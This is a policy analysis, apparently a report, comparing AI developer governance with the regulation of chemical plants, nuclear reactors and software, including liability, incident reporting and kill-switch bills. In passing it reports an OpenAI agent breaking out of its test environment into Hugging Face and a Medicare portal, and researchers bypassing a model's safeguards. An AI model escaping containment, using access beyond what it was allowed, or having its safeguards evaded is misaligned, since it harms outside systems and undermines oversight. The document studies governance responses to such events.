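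The model also provides a good argument for voluntary agreements, because companies can often reduce pollution more cheaply when they choose the method themselves. If each ton costs half as much to remove voluntarily as it would under the law, the company's $20 million buys 40 per cent of the reduction that the law would have required. Waiting for the law offers a one-in-five chance of the full reduction, or 20 per cent on average. A regulator who can get the company to spend close to that $20 million should therefore take the deal. If the chance of a law were 50 per cent, the company would be willing to make the whole reduction voluntarily.

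Several companies are harder to persuade than one, because each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law (Segerson and Miceli, 1997, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*). A company may also sign and then break its word, since few voluntary agreements are legally binding. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) adds this possibility to the model, along with lobbying. In this version, the regulator can punish a company only by asking for the law later, and the company cares less about later costs. Suppose lobbying would cost $10 million and would reduce the cost of obeying the law to $50 million. If the company values a future dollar at 80 cents today, it will keep a promise that costs up to $48 million and break a more expensive one. It might even sign a promise it never intends to keep, to delay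 the law.

Both models assume that a company cares only about its costs, though some managers keep promises because they think they should. But the models help explain why Responsible Care required so little of its members, and they suggest how much to expect from voluntary AI commitments when a law looks unlikely. Two days after the developers signed the White House accord, the national cyber director publicly warned against overregulating AI. If developers believed he spoke for the government, p fell, and so did the amount of safety they would accept to avoid a law. Campaigning for binding rules may therefore improve voluntary commitments even if the bill never passes.

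### How far AI resembles pollution

Most factory emissions are fairly steady and can be measured with instruments, whereas serious AI accidents may be rare, very large and hard for outsiders to count. This strengthens the case against self-regulation, because the gentler forms of pressure that defenders of Responsible Care rely on, such as publicity and embarrassment, work only if somebody can see which companies are doing badly.

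Rare accidents also make it hard to learn whether a voluntary programme works. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 2 per cent a year and a programme reduces it to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 82 per cent without the programme and 90 per cent with it, so the public could learn almost nothing from a decade without one. The chemical studies could detect changes in accident rates because they had thousands of plants, while there are only a few frontier developers. Researchers could also count small accidents and near misses, but only if developers reported them.

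The same difference makes it harder for governments to set numerical limits. A law can limit a factory to so many pounds of benzene a year, but nobody knows how to write a similar limit for the danger from a new model. The industry's expertise matters more here than it does with well-understood chemicals, and an industry body can revise its standards faster than a legislature can. These advantages weaken the case against letting the industry write its own technical standards, but they do not help with enforcement, which is where Responsible Care failed.

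A factory produces its own pollution, whereas criminals commit much of the misuse of AI. Developers have some interest in stopping them, since no company wants to be associated with an attack on a hospital. They can also help each other by sharing what they know about criminals' methods. To that extent the comparison with polluters is unfair, and voluntary cooperation has a better chance of working than it had with emissions.

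Misuse creates a different problem for voluntary programmes, because a criminal refused by nine developers can go to a tenth. If companies responsible for 60 per cent of a pollutant join a programme and clean up, the air gets much better, and the 33/50 programme could do some good with 13 per cent of the eligible companies. A programme against misuse may achieve little until nearly everyone with a comparably capable model has joined, and a voluntary programme cannot make the last company join.

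Domestic law can't reach foreign rivals, and this is often used to argue for going easy on domestic companies. It does weaken the case for binding national rules, because a strict country could lose business to a lax one without becoming much safer. Chemical companies also face foreign competition, but emissions from a foreign factory mostly harm people nearby, while an AI model in one country can break into a server in another. Companies can join a voluntary agreement across borders without a treaty, as chemical companies in many countries have done with Responsible Care. But foreign AI developers can also decline to join, so this difference between the industries is better evidence of the limits of national rules than of the merits of self-regulation.

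Unlike smoke, AI can reduce some of the risks it creates, for example by helping to repair software. Rules that delayed such a model could leave defenders without it while attackers used something similar. This weakens the case for regulation that slows development in general, and gives some support to leaving decisions with companies that can act quickly. The argument is much less relevant to rules about isolating a model during tests, which would have hindered defenders very little.

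Together, these differences favour self-regulation for writing standards and sharing information about criminals. For accidents that mainly hurt outsiders, the comparison with pollution if anything overstates how well self-regulation would work for AI developers, because nobody outside the company measures the equivalent of its emissions.

### Whether AI developers kept their promises

AI companies have a short record of their own. In July 2023 the White House began to collect voluntary commitments from them, and 16 companies eventually signed. They made eight promises, which included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments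 to the White House?*

Companies scored just over half on average, and OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent. They did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero, even though theft is the danger developers have the most obvious reason to protect themselves against. But the study measured disclosure, and a company might guard its weights well without telling potential thieves how. The low score is better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promise to secure weights than that companies broke it.

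At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including many of the same ones, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. That is a higher rate of compliance than the campaigners found when they telephoned chemical plants. But publishing a document is one of the easier promises to keep, and the companies decide what their frameworks require.

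A better test would compare developers that made these promises with similar ones that did not, as economists did for chemical plants. But there are so few developers, and most of the leading American ones signed, so the comparison would have the same weakness as the evidence on INPO.

The accidents of 2026 allow a rough check on what a good score means. OpenAI scored highest for keeping its commitments, yet it was also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. It may look worse than its rivals partly because it searched more of its records and published more of what it found. Still, nothing in its score gave any reason to expect the break-in. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since it graded companies on their procedures and not on their emissions.

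## Chemical plants, reactors and software makers as both target and hazard

A chlorine tank can poison a town if a valve fails or a terrorist blows the tank open. Nuclear reactors and commercial software can also harm outsiders with or without an attacker. American lawmakers have spent decades deciding which of these dangers owners must prevent, which the state should handle, and who pays for the damage. Their decisions are a closer precedent for AI developers than the history of pollution is, because factory smoke does harm without an attacker.

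### Guarding the tank or emptying it

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials feared that terrorists would use chemical plants as weapons. *Homeland Security* (2003), a Government Accountability Office report, cited 123 plants where a worst-case release could put more than a million people at risk. Such figures include everyone within reach of the gas in any direction, although a real cloud would drift one way and miss most of them.

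The government could have the plants better guarded, or it could make their owners reduce the danger of what they stored. Washington's main sewage works did the latter soon after the September 11 attacks, replacing chlorine gas, which arrived in rail tankers, with a bleach solution. More guards would have protected the neighbours only from terrorists, but the switch also protected them from accidental leaks.

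A bill by Senator Jon Corzine would have made the most dangerous plants assess their weaknesses and adopt safer chemicals or processes where practicable. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association behind Responsible Care, led the opposition. It wanted a law, strongly enforced by DHS, that made plants find and fix their security weaknesses, according to EHS Today's *Government Has Failed to Assess Terrorist Threat to Chemical Plants*. The industry would therefore accept rules on how it guarded its chemicals, but not on which chemicals it used. Its technical argument was reasonable, since a plant that keeps less on site may need more deliveries, and a tanker can crash. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

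EPA might not have needed a new law to make chemical plants more secure. Since 1990 the general duty clause of the Clean Air Act has required anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances to identify the dangers of an accidental release, run a safe plant and limit the damage of any release. The act defines an accidental release as an "unanticipated emission", which could include one caused by a terrorist. EPA considered using the clause for security, but it feared losing in court and concluded that new legislation would work better. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the agency when it made that decision, publicly urged it in 2012 to use the clause, but it still did not.

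Meanwhile the industry relied on a voluntary security code, which the American Chemistry Council added to Responsible Care in 2002. Members had to assess their vulnerabilities and make improvements. But GAO told Congress that members owned only about 1,000 plants, or 7 per cent of those that had to plan for accidents under the Clean Air Act. Independent auditors checked that members had security programmes but did not judge whether the measures were good enough.

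A 2003 GAO report concluded that nobody knew how well prepared American chemical plants were. The federal heads of homeland security and environmental protection had already conceded that voluntary efforts alone would not be enough. The industry had nonetheless fought off every attempt to give EPA oversight of plant security, according to Government Executive's *New controls on chemical plant security sought* (2003). A later GAO report found that DHS still could not make plants assess or fix their weaknesses, and that what companies were doing voluntarily remained unclear.

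### The anti-terrorism standards

Congress finally gave DHS that power in October 2006, and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards took effect the next year. GAO's September 2026 audit, *Chemical Security*, describes how they worked. DHS looked for plants where a terrorist attack would do the most harm, and by 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order an owner to correct failures.

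The law treated plants almost entirely as targets. Congress barred DHS from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking any particular measure, so officials could not order a plant to give up chlorine. But DHS classed plants as high-risk mainly by the amount and concentration of the chemicals they held, so an owner could escape the rules by storing less. DHS later told Congress that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings. Some would have done so anyway, and others may have moved the danger elsewhere. Even so, this is some evidence that a security rule can shrink a hazard when doing so saves the owner money.

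In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The owner had never told the Department of Homeland Security about the chemical. Three years later federal investigators concluded that somebody had deliberately started the fire that caused the explosion, a finding others dispute. Whether or not it was arson, the company had stored tons of explosive material in wooden bins near a school and a nursing home. It had $1 million of liability insurance, and the damage came to more than $100 million.

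Congress had to keep renewing the standards, and they expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 for an extension, but Senator Rand Paul, who has also held up the information-sharing act, blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. Three years later Congress had not revived them, although the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups wanted them back, according to the chemical compliance firm 3E.

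DHS can no longer make plants report their stocks, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. CISA told GAO it had not assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that auditors can use. So the government again does not know how secure the plants are.

Owners most miss having people with access to their chemical plants checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, a service only the state can provide. Under the standards, DHS checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The checks cost about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended offering them again on a voluntary basis, but DHS declined, citing the legal and practical difficulties of doing so without a regulatory programme.

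Voluntary cooperation did not fill the gap. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52, according to GAO, and the agency stopped offering most of its free on-site assessments. Company representatives recalled discussing weaknesses candidly with officials they knew, without fear of punishment, and complained that they no longer knew whom to call. The staff cuts explain much of this, but the companies' earlier experience suggests that an agency with the power to punish can also be a trusted partner.

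The lapse did not affect the separate rules on accidents. EPA still makes plants plan for accidental releases. In 2024, more than 20 years after Corzine's bill, it issued a rule requiring some of the most dangerous plants to study safer alternatives. A year later, under a new administration, the agency announced it would reconsider the rule.

### Dividing the duties at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor only if it provides "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) explains that this covers dangers such as earthquakes, floods and broken coolant pipes, none of which requires an attacker. The commission can demand more if the benefits exceed the costs. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it ordered every American operator to plan for keeping reactors cool in worse floods and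 earthquakes than the designers had expected. But in 2019 it dropped a proposal to require that the equipment for this withstand floods and earthquakes as severe as the latest estimates, because a majority of commissioners thought it would cost too much.

Reactor operators have a separate duty to defend against attackers. They hire and pay the guards. Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has defined a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers it says an operator must be able to defeat "with high assurance". The details of this threat are confidential, but the commission made it more severe after 2001. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commission set the level at the largest attack a private security force could reasonably be expected to repel.

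Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in court that this approach was based on what guards could manage rather than what the public needed. An attack could be too strong for private guards and still likely enough to worry about. A federal appeals court upheld the commission's rule in 2009, but a gap remains, because the police or the army would have to arrive in time to deal with any attack the guards could not handle.

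Reactor operators have no duty to design for the most extreme threat, an act of war. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), which the commission inherited from its predecessor, exempts applicants from designing a reactor to survive attack by a foreign government or other enemy of the country. The rule followed a dispute over reactors in Florida, where an objector had raised the danger from weapons in nearby Cuba. Officials replied that no practical design could withstand a modern arsenal and that defending the country was the government's job. A court accepted this reasoning in 1968. The commission's new rules for advanced reactors contain the same exemption, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*.

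Some precautions protect against both attacks and accidents. NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* requires designers of new reactors to study what a large airliner would do to the reactor and, as far as practical, include features that keep the core cool after a crash. Those features work equally well whether the crash is deliberate or accidental.

The table shows how the law divides responsibility for three events at the same plant.

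| Event | Who must prevent it or prepare for it | Who compensates the public |
|---|---|---|
| A coolant pipe breaks | The operator, under its safety licence | Insurers and reactor owners, up to a limit |
| Saboteurs break in | The operator, up to a defined strength of attack | Insurers and reactor owners, up to a limit |
| A foreign air force bombs the plant | The state | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

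An operator attacked by saboteurs is a victim, but its neighbours can still claim compensation. The division of duties depends on what a private company can reasonably do as well as on who is to blame.

### Who pays for a reactor accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. Under the current rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of a reactor takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these sources provide about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's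 liability.

The worked example of a careless company involved an accident that cost other people $19 billion. If that accident happened at a reactor whose owner had no other reactors, the $19 billion would be divided as follows.

| Who pays | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The damaged plant's insurer | 0.50 |
| The damaged reactor's owner | 0.17 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | 15.59 |
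| Nobody, unless Congress acts | 2.74 |

Under Price-Anderson, the owner pays less than 1 per cent of the public's loss, so the scheme gives it little extra reason to take care. In the worked example, another $166 million of liability would lower the risk the company accepts only from 2 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, still far above the best level for society. The scheme ensures that someone can pay victims, but it relies on the commission's licences and inspections to make reactors safe.

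Critics call the limit a subsidy. Damage to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion, while the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get money quickly and reliably. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has yet used up the first layer of insurance, so nobody has tested whether the owners would pay their share as smoothly.

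### Software makers and their customers

Software makers have had far fewer duties of either kind. In 2020 SolarWinds, which makes network management software, unknowingly sent its customers an update in which Russian spies had hidden malicious code. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights and sued CrowdStrike for more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited what it owed to a small fraction of that. A Georgia judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but few customers can afford such a lawsuit, and stranded passengers are in an even weaker position. Courts are generally reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

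President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for a law that would stop powerful software makers from using contracts to escape all liability, and would set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that followed good development practices would get a "safe harbour", or protection from lawsuits. The strategy aimed to place responsibility on whoever could best prevent the harm, not on users or on volunteers who write free code. This is essentially Calabresi's principle of the cheapest cost avoider.

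The software industry resisted, arguing that all complex programs contain flaws, that criminals cause most of the damage, that many customers don't install available fixes, and that lawsuits would discourage new products. These objections had some merit, because a court would need a way to distinguish a careless flaw from an unavoidable one. Officials consulted legal scholars about a suitable standard, but no law had passed when Biden left office in January 2025.

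The government has since retreated even from a much milder measure. A 2022 White House memorandum required companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew it and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

Europe has gone further with a directive that covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, makers of defective software, including AI, can be liable for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, and victims need not prove carelessness. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

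Contracts matter less for the AI accidents of 2026 than for ordinary software. Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's models into its servers, so OpenAI could not rely on a customer contract to limit its liability. But a victim would still have to show that the developer was careless, and what counts as careless programming remains disputed after decades of experience with software.

### What RAND's case studies found

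Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared the American rules for chemical plants and reactors with those for the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government secrets. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The RAND researchers focused mainly on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, so their evidence bears more on developers as targets than on accidents.

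The authorities or industry bodies that made these rules mostly believed that companies would not protect themselves well enough without them. A security failure at a chemical plant or reactor could hurt outsiders more than the company. The rule-makers' belief supports the claim that companies spend too little on security when others bear the loss, but it does not prove that claim.

The chemical standards specified the results required and let each plant choose how to achieve them. A fence makes sense around a factory, for example, but not around a university campus where only one laboratory holds dangerous chemicals. Officials therefore had to judge whether each plan was good enough, and their guidance could become outdated. DHS had not updated its advice on computer security at chemical plants for more than a decade. The nuclear commission has stronger tools. It makes operators report on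 their performance, sends more inspectors to plants with repeated problems, publishes its penalties and can revoke a licence.

In other industries, companies that assessed their own security often fell short. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of defence contractors and found that some lacked basic protections the government had trusted them to install. Officials seldom punished companies that failed an inspection and usually gave them time to fix the problem first. Mitch and colleagues could not say which set of rules produced the best security because too little data was public.

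They also found that AI differed in important ways. Security standards were immature, and there was little precedent for a developer's security failure seriously harming society. But a regulator would deal with only a few companies and could get to know each one. The researchers set out four options for AI, from binding government standards to self-regulation, and thought the choice should depend largely on how dangerous policymakers believed the technology to be.

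### What carries over to AI developers

The nuclear division of duties could work for AI in outline. A developer could have one duty to protect its model weights from a defined class of thieves and another to keep its models inside their test environments. The state would deal with foreign spies whom no company could stop. RAND's five security levels for model weights could be a starting point for defining the class of thieves.

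Developers can also reduce the hazard itself, as Washington's sewage works did when it replaced chlorine gas with bleach. A company could run hacking tests on computers with no internet connection, or leave material about biological weapons out of a model's training data. These steps would help whether the danger came from a thief, a criminal customer or the model itself. They can sacrifice more than the switch to bleach did, though. Bleach disinfects sewage about as well as chlorine gas does, but a model without knowledge of hacking is much less useful for repairing software.

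Regulators of reactors and chemical plants can rely on physics. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor produces after it shuts down and roughly how far a chlorine cloud will travel, so DHS could list dangerous chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a new AI model. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can differ in how well they hack and how readily they break rules.

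AI also lacks a settled safety standard. The standard for reactors, "adequate protection", is vague too, but decades of engineering codes, licensing decisions and accidents have given it a meaning. The government began licensing reactors long before it had that experience, and Three Mile Island exposed serious gaps in what it knew, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The chemical standards suggest one way to start. A rule could require developers to keep a model under test from reaching outsiders' computers, and let each developer work out how to do so.

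Reactors are easier to regulate than AI models because they stay in one place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees 94 reactors at 54 sites, knows who lives nearby and requires plans to protect people within about ten miles of most of them. An AI model can harm somebody on another continent, as Australia's Medicare agency discovered, so no developer can mark out an area that contains everyone it endangers. The commission can also close a reactor, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.

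Shared liability would be harder to arrange with so few companies. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum together had to match the total that reactor owners contribute, each would have to promise about $2.6 billion. The largest could afford it, but they would be paying for accidents at rivals whose work they cannot inspect, and a foreign developer could stay out. Copying only the limit on liability would be dangerous, because reactor owners who benefit from that limit also answer to a regulator that can refuse them a licence, and American AI developers have no such regulator.

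## Rules that treat AI developers as a source of hazard

Those who argue that frontier AI developers are a source of hazard call for binding duties on them. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws imposing some such duties, and members of Congress had put forward at least six bills or drafts that would add more. A duty corrects developers' incentives only if it makes them pay for more of the harm they could do to others, or take precautions they would not have taken voluntarily.

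### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues rated four ways to secure frontier AI on how much security each would provide, how likely developers would be to comply, and how well it would limit cost and trouble for the industry.

| Option | Security | Compliance | Spares the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Government approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
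| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | High |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department authority over high-risk models. Companies that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model would have the strictest duties. They would have to submit a security plan, admit inspectors, let government hackers test their defences and report serious security incidents within 72 hours. The regulator could halt training or fine a company $10 million or more for a systemic failure, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the company fixed the failure.

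Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a share of its revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would then pay at most $200 million, a small fraction of the $19 billion that other people would lose in the worked example. Regulators would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections and the power to halt training.

The government could buy AI only from developers whose security an accredited assessor has checked, but a developer that didn't want federal contracts could ignore the rule. An industry consortium could certify its own members, but even the industry bodies that set security standards for the electricity grid and payment cards rely on powers that come from government.

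Self-regulation with public-private collaboration is another name for cooperative defence. Officials would share intelligence, help write standards, test developers' defences and help vet their staff. This approach scored low because it would address only particular problems, and only at companies that chose to take part. The ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes and mainly concern theft, misuse and tampering. The low score may be too high for accidents, since intelligence about foreign spies does not help a developer keep its own model from escaping a test environment.

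Even with the ratings, the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers believe AI to be. Strict rules cost the most and may lead companies to do only what inspectors check. Mitch and colleagues think companies might take rules more seriously if they wrote the rules themselves. The record of Responsible Care, which the chemical industry wrote for itself, is a reason to doubt that.

### Duties to publish and report

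SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the most serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report such risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it requires reports within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed the third state law in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies it as the only one of the three that requires outside audits.

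These laws turn developers' promises into legal obligations. A developer that ignored the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit risked only embarrassment, but California can now seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. Each company still writes its own framework, so it could reduce its legal risk by promising less. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* points out that the state laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate.

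California's reporting duty also has a gap. A developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but many break-ins would meet neither condition. This helps explain Toner's observation that no frontier-model policy in force in July would have required anyone to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face.

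The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

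The European duties also bind American companies that sell in Europe. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so it is doubtful whether the act covered that model.

### The export controls of June 2026

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme through which the government can examine certain frontier models before release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that earlier drafts gave officials 90 days of access to a model, while the final order gave them 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing.

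Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says Anthropic attributed the letter to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model would find software flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

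The department lifted the controls at the end of June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactively finding and dealing with security problems. By then the administration had also put pressure on OpenAI, which at first released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted.

The letter treated Anthropic's models as dangerous only in foreign hands, and it did not limit how any developer tested its own models. On 19 June, while the controls were in force, OpenAI's internal agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

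Two think tanks from opposite sides of American politics concluded that the voluntary programme was really an unofficial licensing system. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, citing the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same argument after the administration reportedly finalised the programme's rules in early August but declined to publish them. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful because the order also provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a binding system would need.

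Secrecy weakens whatever effect the programme has on safety. If developers do not know what leads to an order, they cannot tell whether better safeguards or better relations with the White House would help them avoid one.

### Investigating accidents

Congress may replace these improvised measures with a law. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) described how the Democrats' victories in both chambers in November would lead to closer scrutiny of AI. Some Republicans are interested too. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that seven of the new House group's 26 founders were Republicans. But bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and the White House opposes regulating AI, so Congress might have to override a veto.

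A September 2026 bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could come from one party. Johnson reports that the board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and forensic specialists, and examine near misses as well as break-ins. It would not assign fault or liability.

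Markey's board would investigate accidents without assigning blame, as the United States does with plane crashes, which makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes. Taxpayers would fund the investigations, and developers would no longer control inquiries into their own accidents. The board would affect developers' incentives indirectly, by giving customers, insurers and legislators better facts. It would not require developers to pay for anything or change how they run tests.

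The board would cover AI-driven hacks that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. A hack of Hugging Face might not qualify, and a hack of an Australian government portal almost certainly would not, though the board might still cover such cases as near misses. Congress could remove the doubt by basing the board's authority on who ran the model rather than whose computers it broke into.

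A separate bipartisan bill came in November, during the run of computer outages. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that the bill would also add safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies and improve coordination between CISA and technology suppliers.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants compulsory incident reports as well as the power to investigate, because a board cannot investigate an accident it has not heard about. Arnold also wants more information about how developers use their models internally.

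### Orders to shut a model down

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models, and DHS could order them to do so in an emergency such as a loss of control. A company could owe $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. CISA would write the detailed rules.

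OpenAI's staff had a switch and could have stopped the test on 27 June, but they let it run. DHS could not have overruled them, because nobody outside the company knew what was happening. The bill would also require developers to report incidents, which may be more useful than the switch.

The penalty for ignoring an order comes to $7.3 billion a year. If the fine were its only concern, a developer that earned more than that from a model would find it cheaper to pay than to obey a long shutdown. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, the bill would also apply only to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI. A rich laboratory that had not yet sold anything could therefore train a dangerous model without being covered.

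### Making developers pay

Liability would affect what developers spend before an accident. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law under which a frontier developer would owe compensation for catastrophic harm even if it had been careful. Courts would decide the cases. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included more than 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

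Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to smaller businesses. If it published a model's weights, it would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

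A company that could pay for all the damage would then have reason to spend as much on safety as is best for society. A company that could not pay would lack that incentive, and the proposal's main provisions do not include compulsory insurance. The model law also would not cover accidents like those of 2026, because none of the known ones came close to the threshold. Their victims would have to rely on ordinary law.

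Some people think ordinary law is enough. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, urged Congress at a House hearing on 2 December to use the laws it already has. Chilson traced the Hugging Face break-in to human decisions, since people had designed the test environment, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He thinks the law can require them to take reasonable care. Chilson accepts that developers can be a source of hazard and disagrees mainly about the remedy.

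The main American hacking law is poorly suited to these accidents because it makes people criminally liable only if they intended to get into a computer without permission, and in many of the cases nobody had told the model to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the law so that developers would be criminally liable for what their agents do.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers would presumably pay for it. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

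Ball's shield would remove some of a developer's reason to prevent misuse, so the public would gain only if certifiers demanded more care than developers would take under the threat of lawsuits. Certifiers who compete for developers' business have a motive to demand less, so the government would have to watch them closely. The shield covers only what customers do, so it would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

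### Standards and examiners

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill combines several of these tools. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a company's duties would grow with its size.

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical incidents, and publish each new model's abilities and risks |
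| Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years | Retain a licensed verifier with access to all relevant records |

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Losing control of a model would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Safety frameworks would also have to cover models that a developer uses only internally.

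The bill's test of adequate care is weaker. A verifier would judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the worked example, the company spends $32 million on safety and leaves a total expected loss of $400 million, including its own. If its model were worth $1 billion to society, the company would pass, even though spending another $60 million would have cut other people's expected loss by $361 million. Under a better test, the verifier would check whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

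Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to please them. To address this, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) had defended private verifiers as more agile than a federal regulator. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected on other grounds, arguing that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

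ARI's own blueprint would give the government more of the work. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and never lower them. Government examiners would check whether a developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. The blueprint is modeled on the Federal Reserve's ongoing supervision of the largest banks.

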